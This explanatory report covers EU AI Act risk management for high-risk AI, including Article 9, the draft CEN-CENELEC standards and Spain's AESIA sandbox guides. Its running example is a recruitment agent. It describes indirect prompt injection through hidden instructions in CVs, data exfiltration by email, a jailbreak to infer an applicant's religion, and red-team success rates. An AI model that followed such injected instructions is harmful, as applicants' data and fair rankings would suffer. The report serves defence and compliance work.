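# Risk management for high-risk AI: hazard registers, adversarial testing, restricted tool use and fallback modes

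## What the law requires and the terms needed to follow it

In product safety, risk management means finding out how a product could hurt people, estimating how likely and serious the harm would be, reducing it, and recording the decisions. Makers of medical devices and industrial machinery have done this for decades. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends the practice to artificial intelligence. Once its main duties apply, anyone who sells a "high-risk" AI system in the EU will have to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life.

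The Act covers many kinds of software, but it is difficult to apply when a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text) reads documents written by strangers and acts on them. One example is a recruitment assistant that opens CVs, ranks the applicants and emails them.

### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system by what it is for, and hardly at all by how it works. It bans a few uses outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. Most systems are subject to few duties or none. High-risk systems fall between these two groups and face the strictest rules for systems that a company may still sell. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up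 copy of the Act, gives the article's current wording.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is under Annex I, which lists EU product laws such as the one on medical devices. The system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that a feature that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

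The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives its eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III covers software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers.

A system in one of these areas can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must then document that judgement before sale and register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their CVs usually counts as profiling.

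Classification therefore depends largely on the "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general assistant whose materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses counts as intended for them too, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If a product's advertising shows it screening applicants, excluding that use in the terms of service does not take it out of the high-risk category. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as treating human oversight as a condition of compliance and never as a way out of the category. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

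### Provider, deployer and model supplier

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a CV-screening assistant under its brand and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built the assistant for itself would be both provider and deployer.

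Most such products run on a language model from a third company, which has separate duties as the supplier of a general-purpose model. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) points out that the model supplier's compliance work does not cover the finished product, so the builder needs enough information from its suppliers to test the whole system. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on that information and on technical access.

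After the sale, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A company that bought a general office assistant and set it to rank job applicants would fall under the last rule and take on every duty in Article 9. The original provider must then help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

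### When the system is an agent

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out by calling tools such as email, databases or a code interpreter. For example, a recruiter might ask an agent to arrange interviews with the five best applicants. The agent would read the CVs, rank them, look up free hours in a calendar and write to the five it chose. Each of these actions happens through a tool call, which is a request by the model for other software to perform an action. To book an interview, the model sends a request for Tuesday at ten, and the calendar program makes the booking. This separation is important for safety because the software around the model can refuse the request.

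The AI Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's preliminary view, given in a help-desk answer for companies titled *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is that the existing definition of an AI system already covers them. An agent is therefore high-risk under the same two routes as any other AI system. Nannini and colleagues compare two agents built the same way. The one that screens CVs falls under the full high-risk regime, while the one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. Splitting an agent into modest parts will probably not change its classification, since complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole under the Commission's draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox reads it.

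An agent's wrong step can take effect before anyone has looked at it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody relies on it. The agent also receives its employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as text through the same channel, and nothing in the model reliably keeps the two apart. For these reasons, Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This seems right for risk management in particular, since a provider can hardly assess the danger of an action it has not listed.

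### The vocabulary of risk and attack

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act doesn't define "hazard", although Article 9 uses the word, so engineers use the usual product-safety terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the possibility that the recruitment agent treats text in a CV as an instruction. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to the hazard, such as when the agent opens a doctored CV while it has access to other applicants' files and to outgoing email. Harm is the resulting injury or rights violation, such as when a stranger receives those applicants' private data by email. To estimate the risk, the provider asks how often that would happen and how many people it would hurt.

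Suppose the provider now stops the agent from emailing anyone except the applicant whose file is open. The mass leak becomes much harder, but a doctored CV might still get its author an undeserved interview. The risk that remains after such control measures is the residual risk. The provider records all this in a hazard register (also called a risk register), a maintained list of hazards with their estimated risks, controls, tests, owners and residual risks. One entry might list the hazard "agent follows instructions in CVs", the email restriction, the test that checks the restriction and the engineer responsible for it. The risk management file is the wider set of records and other documents that the process produces, including the register and, for example, the test reports and the signed decision to release.

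The remaining terms come from security engineering.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An attack that gives a model instructions contrary to its intended use. It is indirect when the attacker hides them in data the model reads, such as a web page or a CV. | A CV contains a hidden line telling the agent to rank its author first. |
| Jailbreak | Input from a user that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. | A recruiter rewords a forbidden question until the assistant guesses an applicant's religion. |
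| Red teaming | Testing in which people or programs attack a system in order to find its failures before others do. | Before release, testers feed the agent several hundred doctored CVs. |
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The unit must always be stated. | Twelve of 400 doctored CVs reach the shortlist: 3% of attempts. |
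| Deny-by-default | A permission rule that blocks every action unless someone has expressly allowed it. | The agent may read CVs and propose interview times; every other tool call fails. |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs running code can reach. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised test programme and a different thing. | The agent's code for reading a spreadsheet runs without network access. |
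| Fallback mode | A reduced way of operating that a system enters when it cannot safely continue as normal. | After a suspected attack, the system stops ranking and passes applications to a recruiter unsorted. |

### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* has ten paragraphs. The first requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. Paragraph 2 requires the provider to plan and run it as a continuous process over the AI system's entire lifecycle, with regular review and updating. An assessment written before launch and never updated would not qualify.

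The process has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that come to light through post-market monitoring, the provider's collection of experience from systems already in use.
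4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks from the first step.

Providers probably have to reduce the risks of misuse as well as estimate them, even though the fourth step refers back only to the first, which covers intended use. Paragraph 5 requires reducing the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2. Under *Recital 65*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, providers should also mitigate foreseeable risks in light of both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. They should document and explain their choice of measures and, where relevant, involve outside experts and stakeholders. They are not expected to retrain the system specifically to deal with misuse, but the recital encourages them to consider it.

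The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in a CV, may not meet this definition, because the applicant is arguably not using the system at all. But the recital separately mentions risks from the interaction between a system and its environment, and an agent's environment consists largely of text by other people. A provider who left prompt injection out of the register because the applicant is not a user would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk.

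Paragraph 3 limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The recruitment agent's provider therefore need not address an employer's decision to hire fewer people. Prompt injection is covered because, although training may never make a language model immune to it, the provider can restrict which tools the model can call, which is a design measure. Under paragraph 4, the provider must also consider how measures interact. For example, detailed logs help to trace an attack but also create another store of applicants' personal data.

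Under paragraph 5, the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must both be judged acceptable. Acceptable entries in the hazard register are not enough on their own, because small risks can add up. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable" and does not specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, may disagree later. European standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules.

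The same paragraph puts the measures in order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what they can be expected to know. For the recruitment agent, removing the power to email strangers is a design measure, an alarm on unusual database queries is a control, and a sentence in the manual warning recruiters about suspicious CVs is information. The warning is not a substitute for removing the email permission if the provider could feasibly have done so.

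Paragraphs 6 to 8 cover testing. Its stated purpose is to find the most appropriate measures, so a test that only confirms design decisions already made misses part of that purpose. Tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. They may take place in real-world conditions under separate safeguards. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, and during development as appropriate, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand.

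That last phrase suits language models, which can respond differently to the same input. The Act again gives no numbers, but a provider might, for example, require an attack success rate below 1%, shown with 95% confidence. If every attack fails, the provider needs 299 independent attempts to support the claim, because a system with a true rate of 1% would withstand all 299 with a probability of 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If one attack succeeds, the provider needs 473 attempts. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the provider from running 50 attempts, seeing one success and then deciding that 2% is acceptable.

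How strict a threshold is depends on whether it applies per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can try 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than that.

The second-to-last paragraph requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which for a recruitment agent might mean applicants for apprenticeships or people with disabilities. The last paragraph allows companies that already run a risk management process under other EU law, as makers of medical devices do, to combine it with the one required here.

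### Cybersecurity and the deployer's duties

Article 15(5) deals with attackers directly. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack: tampering with training data or with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and the exploitation of model flaws. (Article 15(4), its neighbour, concerns faults and errors, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans.)

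The list does not name prompt injection. The general rule still covers it, because the employer asked for the CV but did not authorise the instructions inside it. Prompt injection arguably also falls under "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A jailbreak by the deployer's own recruiter fits less well here, because the recruiter is an authorised user. It fits better under foreseeable misuse in Article 9, but it needs an entry in the register whichever provision applies.

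Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it. The deployer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system in operation and keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months. If it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

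Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must inform those people, including job applicants.

The provider uses the deployer's reports in the third step of Article 9(2). Without them, the provider would have little information for the "continuous" process after launch.

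### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

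Secondary accounts disagree about when the EU adopted this amendment, probably because it passed through several stages. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), its entry in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives that as the date of signature. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

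Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A product whose maker keeps replacing the underlying language model may soon lose that exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

The amendment did not change Article 9 or Articles 12 to 15. It changed Article 10, on data, mainly by moving the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new article. It also changed Article 11 so that small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, may use the simplified technical documentation that the Act already allowed smaller firms. Some of its other provisions affect the scope of Articles 9 to 15. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where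 product laws in Section A of Annex I already give equivalent protection, so that particular duties can be limited. High-risk systems that meet the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, now count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, whose products follow their own sectoral laws, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

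Outside the EU, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, required deployers of high-risk AI to run a risk management programme. In 2025 legislators postponed its start date, and anyone relying on it should check whether the duty still applies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to draw up and carry out a risk management plan.

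## The draft European standards for risk management and cybersecurity

Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable and test thresholds to be set in advance, but gives no method for determining either. The EU usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries, do most of this work for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has drafted a standard on risk management, prEN 18228, and another on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. The "pr" in "prEN" marks a draft and is dropped when the standard is adopted.

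### What a harmonised standard gives a provider

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but providers do it to gain a "presumption of conformity". Under Article 40 of the Act, as the European Commission restates it in its request to the standards bodies, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to such a standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. If the recruitment agent's provider had followed the standard, an inspector who doubted its risk process would have to show where it fell short of the law. Otherwise, the provider would have to explain from scratch why its process was good enough.

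After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission must still review it and publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption starts, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

One AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, has been cited in the Official Journal. It covers quality management systems, the procedures by which a company governs, documents and checks its own development work. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act and leaves risk management and cybersecurity to other standards in the series. Following EN 18286 therefore gives a provider no presumption that its hazard register satisfies Article 9 or that its defences satisfy Article 15.

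The standards for those two articles are still drafts. In May 2026, JTC 21 sent both to "enquiry", the stage at which national members comment. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that a third draft, prEN 18283 on bias, opened for comment only in October and that the remaining standards were still under development in early December. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, so a provider that waits for the final text may have little time to apply it.

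The drafts are also for sale. Free samples contain the table of contents, introduction, scope and some of the definitions, so anyone who has not paid can see which topics each clause covers but not what it requires.

### The process in prEN 18228

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, is for providers of any size and covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes damage to property, the environment or infrastructure when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. It excludes risks to the provider itself. If the recruitment agent leaks applicants' files, the leak belongs in the register because of its effects on the applicants, but the provider's fine and lost customers are left out.

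The method comes from product safety, and the draft takes its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, identifies fundamental rights as the main addition. Product safety already covers harms such as an overdose from an infusion pump. A provider of AI must also consider discrimination and intrusions into privacy, and decide when such risks are acceptable.

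That decision comes before any analysis of hazards. The draft places the acceptability criteria in its clause on the basic requirements and makes management responsible for the policy for setting them. For the recruitment agent, a criterion might be that no more than one application in 10,000 may lead to the disclosure of somebody's private data. The same clause covers staff competence, the risk management plan and the risk management file.

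Risk analysis comes next and covers the intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse and the system characteristics that affect risk, followed by the hazards and hazardous situations. The Act leaves the scope of misuse open, but the draft's notes help by stating that misuse can be intentional and that foreseeable behaviour includes that of all types of relevant users. A recruiter who deliberately jailbreaks the assistant therefore falls within the analysis. Whether an applicant who hides instructions in a CV counts as a "relevant user" depends on a definition that is not in the free sample.

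The provider then estimates each risk and, according to VDE, evaluates it against the criteria, for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Testing has its own clause, with headings for the test plan, real-world testing, monitoring and reporting. The plan must be a written document in the risk management file, which makes it harder to choose the tests after seeing which ones the system passes.

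The provider then puts control measures in place, verifies that they work and evaluates the residual risk of each hazard. The draft has a separate clause for the overall residual risk, since individually acceptable risks can add up. Suppose the recruitment agent has 12 independent hazards, each of which meets the criterion and harms one application in 10,000. Together they harm about one application in 830, or 240 a year if the system handles 200,000. According to VDE, a provider that finds the overall risk unacceptable may not sell the system. If the risk is acceptable, the provider documents what remains and describes it in the instructions for use.

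The process continues after a final review, once customers have the product. The provider collects information, reviews it and decides what to do. VDE stresses the system's logs as a source of this information. For some of its requirements, the draft relies on a companion standard, prEN 18229-1, which is also unfinished. The risk management draft cites the companion as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version of the companion that national bodies circulated in July, mentions only logging of these in its title. The committee seems to have been dividing up the material while the risk management draft was out for comment.

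### Why the draft names no acceptable level of risk

Under prEN 18228, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not specify an acceptable level. ISO 14971 takes the same approach for medical devices. This approach is also defensible for AI, though less so when the harm is to someone's rights.

One argument in its favour is that the standard has to serve every high-risk use, and a figure that suits a surgical robot would mean little for software that scores exams. Even within recruitment, a single figure can mislead. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in the first group and 20 in the second. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, recommends 40 people from the first and 16 from the second. If the standard capped the gap between the groups' recommendation rates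 at ten percentage points, this tool would fail with a gap of 24 points, even though qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being recommended. A tool that recommended 30 people from each group would pass, although at least ten of its choices from the second group would be unqualified. When the groups differ in this way, no tool can satisfy every common definition of fairness, so somebody has to choose between those definitions.

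In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. If that is correct, a committee of engineers and company representatives should not decide how much discrimination Europeans have to accept.

But if the committee does not set the criterion, the provider does, and the provider has a commercial interest in the answer. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, objects to companies increasingly setting the standards for their own AI systems. Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, as Napolitano points out, so one company may set the criterion, run the test and declare that the system passed. One firm selling a CV-screening tool could accept wrongful disclosures in one application per 1,000, and another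 in one per 100,000. Both could say they had followed the process, and applicants would have no way of telling the two products apart.

This objection seems strongest for fundamental rights. A maker of surgical robots can compare its accident rate with those of surgeons and earlier machines, and an outside body checks its work. A provider of recruitment software has few such reference points. Two annexes in the draft offer some help, one on criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and one on the objective evidence behind the criteria, but both are non-binding guidance.

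The bias draft, prEN 18283, contains a more useful constraint. According to Napolitano, providers must identify the groups at risk, justify the metric they choose for each risk, set their error tolerances before testing, and record all of this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation. A provider could still choose a lax tolerance, but could not loosen it after a bad result without leaving a record. The profile goes to the authorities, not to the people the system assesses, so a rejected applicant still could not check it.

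An authority could reject a provider's lax criterion for acceptable risk even after the Official Journal cites the final standard, because Article 9(5) requires risk to be acceptable and a standard cannot lower that requirement. The standard sets no level of acceptable risk, so the presumption of conformity would probably cover only how a provider chose its level. Nobody has yet tested this point in court.

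### Does Article 9 itself put the measures in order?

prEN 18228 has a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control", a ranking of safety measures that engineers have long used. VDE gives its three stages as inherently safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. VDE also claims that Article 9 "does not describe any prioritization" of the measures, which would make the hierarchy a contribution of the standard alone.

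The claim does not fit Article 9(5), which reserves mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. The provider has to consider design first, because it cannot otherwise know which risks those are.

VDE has a stronger argument about the last stage, information for deployers. Article 9(5) requires this information whether or not any risk remains after the other measures, so it is not a last resort. The list in Article 9(5) also has no stated order of priority.

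A provider that decides not to follow prEN 18228 must still reduce risks through design before relying on warnings, whatever happens to the draft standard.

### Cybersecurity measures in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18282, supports Article 15(5), the Act's rule on protecting systems against attackers. Under the draft, the provider describes the circumstances in which the system operates, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and determines which risks are relevant. Those risks then feed into the general risk management process rather than a second, separate one.

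Feeding them in will take some translation, because the two drafts do not define risk in quite the same way. In prEN 18228, risk concerns harm to people. The cybersecurity draft includes that definition too, but it also defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that refers to harm to an organisation. A security team might rate the theft of the recruitment agent's confidential instructions as serious, because a competitor could copy them, and the exposure of one applicant's health record as minor. For Article 9, those ratings would have to be reversed. A provider would presumably look for guidance in the cybersecurity draft's clause linking risk acceptance to the wider system's control measures.

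The draft sorts its measures by the five verbs of Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The free definitions cover two of these. Detection means identifying attacks or attempted attacks. Control means limiting, containing or managing their consequences over time, which is narrower than the everyday engineering use of "control" for any safety measure. For hidden instructions in a CV, the five might look like this:

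| Kind of measure | Possible example in the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Software strips invisible text from a CV before the agent reads it. |
| Detect | An alarm sounds when the agent asks for other applicants' files while it is reading a CV. |
| Respond | The system halts outgoing email and alerts a recruiter. |
| Resolve | Engineers close the route that the attacker used and correct any rankings it changed. |
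| Control | The agent can open only one applicant's file at a time, so a successful attack exposes little. |

A provider that relied on prevention alone would have nothing left once an attacker found wording that the filter missed.

The contents page lists all five headings under each problem named in Article 15(5), from poisoned training data to model flaws. Threats to generative AI, including large language models, have a single heading without subdivisions, and the next clause begins one page later. That leaves little room for guidance on prompt injection, which matters most for these systems, although other clauses may also cover it.

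The draft's definitions are more helpful because, unlike Article 15(5), they name prompt injection and define both its indirect form and its direct form, in which the attacker gives the instructions straight to the system. A doctored CV fits the indirect definition. If the final standard keeps these definitions, a provider will find it hard to argue that such an attack lies outside its cybersecurity duties.

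### Testing by attack, and the risk that remains

The draft has separate clauses for adversarial testing, in which testers give the system inputs meant to make it fail, and for "composite and red-team testing". The part on adversarial testing includes the choice of relevant attacks, the design and execution of the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

Those assumptions can change a result greatly. Suppose testers who know nothing about the recruitment agent's CV filter succeed in 1% of attack attempts, while testers who have read its code succeed in 30%. If a test report gives only the first figure and doesn't state what the testers knew, an inspector can learn very little from it about the risk from an attacker who has studied the product.

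Another heading covers "life cycle triggers" for testing. Replacing the underlying language model would be an obvious trigger, since the new model may fail on attacks that the old one resisted. A further heading covers acceptance criteria. According to the scope clause, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. As described, this goes further than prEN 18228, but only buyers of the full text can see whether the criteria include numbers.

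CEN-CENELEC writes in the introduction that AI-specific cybersecurity risks cannot be fully eliminated and that the document offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. The aim is a level of resilience "appropriate" to the system's purpose and context. This is realistic for prompt injection, so an inspector should be suspicious of a register that gives its residual risk as zero. A credible entry would give the measured success rate of attacks, the test conditions and the damage that a successful attack could still do.

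The same introduction lets a provider use alternative measures where a specific technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is useful because security techniques for AI change quickly, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But a careless provider could also use the rule to skip techniques it could reasonably have applied, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how closely authorities read the justifications.

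The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and networks, though those requirements still apply. This boundary is awkward for an agent, because limits on which tools the model can call are ordinary access control but also among the best defences against prompt injection. A provider would be wise to record these limits in the same register as the AI-specific measures.

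### Whether the framework fits agents

Neither draft mentions agents or tool calls in its headings, but both start from the Act's definition of an AI system, so they also cover agents. Whether an agent can meet the requirements is disputed.

Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently comply with the Act. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after release. The recruitment agent might keep notes on past hiring decisions and consult them when it ranks new applicants. After six months, it may rank people differently from the version the provider tested. If the provider can trace the change to the notes, it can test again and update the register. Otherwise, it no longer knows which of its risk estimates still hold, and the evidence in the file no longer describes the system in use.

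The draft process addresses the concern about drift in general, since it runs throughout the life cycle and includes collecting and reviewing information after sale. However, reviewers can only work with changes that somebody notices and can explain, so drift that nobody can trace remains a concern.

A provider could also limit what the agent is able to do, so that its behaviour matters less. If the email software blocks messages to anyone except the current applicant, it will keep blocking them however the model changes. Such limits can prevent harmful actions but not harmful judgements. An agent that has drifted into marking down older applicants does harm through its ranking, which is what the employer bought it to produce. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk of each hazard to be acceptable, so one such hazard is enough to make the system fail this requirement.

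The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues seems right, but only for agents built in a certain way. A provider can keep the same model version, clear or record the agent's memory, and log each ranking together with the material it was based on. The product may be less capable, but the provider would be able to trace its changes.

The final standards could settle how much of this a provider must do, but outsiders have few ways to follow the work of the committee, JTC 21. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). In July 2025, a civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards, do not publish the minutes of their meetings and lack a balanced membership (European Ombudsman,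 *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission in her decision on the complaint, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of harmonised standards* (25 November 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also made several suggestions for greater openness, which she announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She asked the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures, but her suggestions do not oblige JTC 21 to publish anything.

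## Spain's test programme and the hazard register

While the European standards remain drafts, a provider can use free guides from Spain to start a hazard register. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) published 16 guides and a set of checklists in December 2025. The guides came from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test programme that began in April 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. They have no legal force, so following them gives no presumption of conformity.

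### What the programme tested

AESIA reports that the government chose the 12 systems from 41 proposals and appointed 40 independent experts to advise the companies. The systems came from six fields: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and in vitro diagnostics. *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025), published by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, lists Airbus and the identity-verification firm Veridas among the participants. Spain's data protection agency and central bank also took part, as possible future supervisors.

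Each company first diagnosed its own system with a checklist for each of 12 requirements. For every recommended measure, it recorded how hard the measure would be to apply and chose one of eight "maturity levels", such as "documented and not implemented". The answers were used in a plan for closing the gaps. The programme also included a simulation of the conformity assessment that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system.

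Official accounts differ on how realistic the testing was. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) describes the sandbox as a place to test a system "under real conditions". AESIA's manual for the checklists (2025) calls it a "theoretical testing environment" that focuses on training, support and advice. The manual is probably more reliable, since it explains what the companies did.

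The announcement mentions technical tests of robustness, sensitivity, demographic bias and error rates, but gives no results. It doesn't mention prompt injection or the misuse of tools. The checklists cannot fill this gap, because they record only whether a measure exists and whether the company has documented it. A company could truthfully mark a filter against malicious input as "documented and implemented" even if the filter missed half the attacks.

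Eleven of the 12 systems completed the programme, which closed on 12 June 2026, according to the ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The guides came out six months earlier, so they cannot include lessons from the final months. They also predate the Digital Omnibus, and AESIA promised to update them once the EU had adopted it.

### From hazard to control

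AESIA's *Risk management guideline* explains the process using an imaginary system that recommends which employees a company should promote. AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025) explains that this is one of five hypothetical systems used throughout the series. The example therefore shows how AESIA would fill in a register rather than how any participant did.

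The provider first sets its "risk appetite", the highest risk it will accept. In AESIA's example, probability runs from 1 (unlikely) to 3 (very likely) and impact from 1 (very low) to 5 (critical). Multiplying them gives a score of up to 15. An appetite of around 12 would be high, and one of around 3 would be low. The appetite should be very low for an insulin pump but can be much higher for a film recommender. For the promotion system, AESIA sets it at 4.

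Next, the provider describes the context in which people will use the system, including the fundamental rights at stake. For promotions, AESIA names non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. The provider then lists the system's components, looks for threats to each one and writes down the risk each threat creates. For instance, the training data might over-represent one group, which could lead to discriminatory promotions. AESIA's "threat" roughly corresponds to a hazard in product safety, and its "risk" to the resulting harm.

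AESIA (2025) adds an annex of common components to help with the inventory. The annex covers people, data, software and processes, but has no entry for tools the system can call or actions it can take. This is a serious gap for agents. If the promotion system could also write salary changes to the payroll, a provider working through the annex would list the training database but might never list the system's ability to change pay.

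The provider scores each risk and compares it with the appetite. If the score is too high, it has four options:

- It can mitigate the risk with further controls, which AESIA expects to be the usual first choice.
- It can accept the risk and its consequences.
- It can avoid the risk by giving up the activity that causes it.
- It can transfer the risk, for example by buying insurance. As AESIA points out, this option suits risks to the organisation. A payout to the provider does nothing for an employee whose data has leaked.

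Finally, the provider schedules the controls, documents the residual risks and sets dates for review. Risks that emerge after the sale go through the same steps. AESIA suggests no review interval, but an agent's provider should at least reopen the register whenever it changes the model, the tools or their permissions.

Following these steps is not quite enough to satisfy Article 9. AESIA allows a provider to stop adding controls once a risk is within the risk appetite, and to weigh the cost of each measure. But the design duty in Article 9(5) is limited only by technical feasibility. The steps also treat risks one at a time and include no judgement on the overall residual risk.

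### One complete entry

AESIA follows one risk in the promotion system, the disclosure of employees' personal data, from start to finish. The table presents it as a register entry. AESIA's example has no test, owner or review date, so those rows and the hazardous situation are invented.

| Column | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The data owner, the person responsible for the data | AESIA |
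| Hazard | The data owner leaks data, deliberately or by accident | AESIA |
| Hazardous situation | A file with named employees' appraisals reaches someone with no right to see it | Invented |
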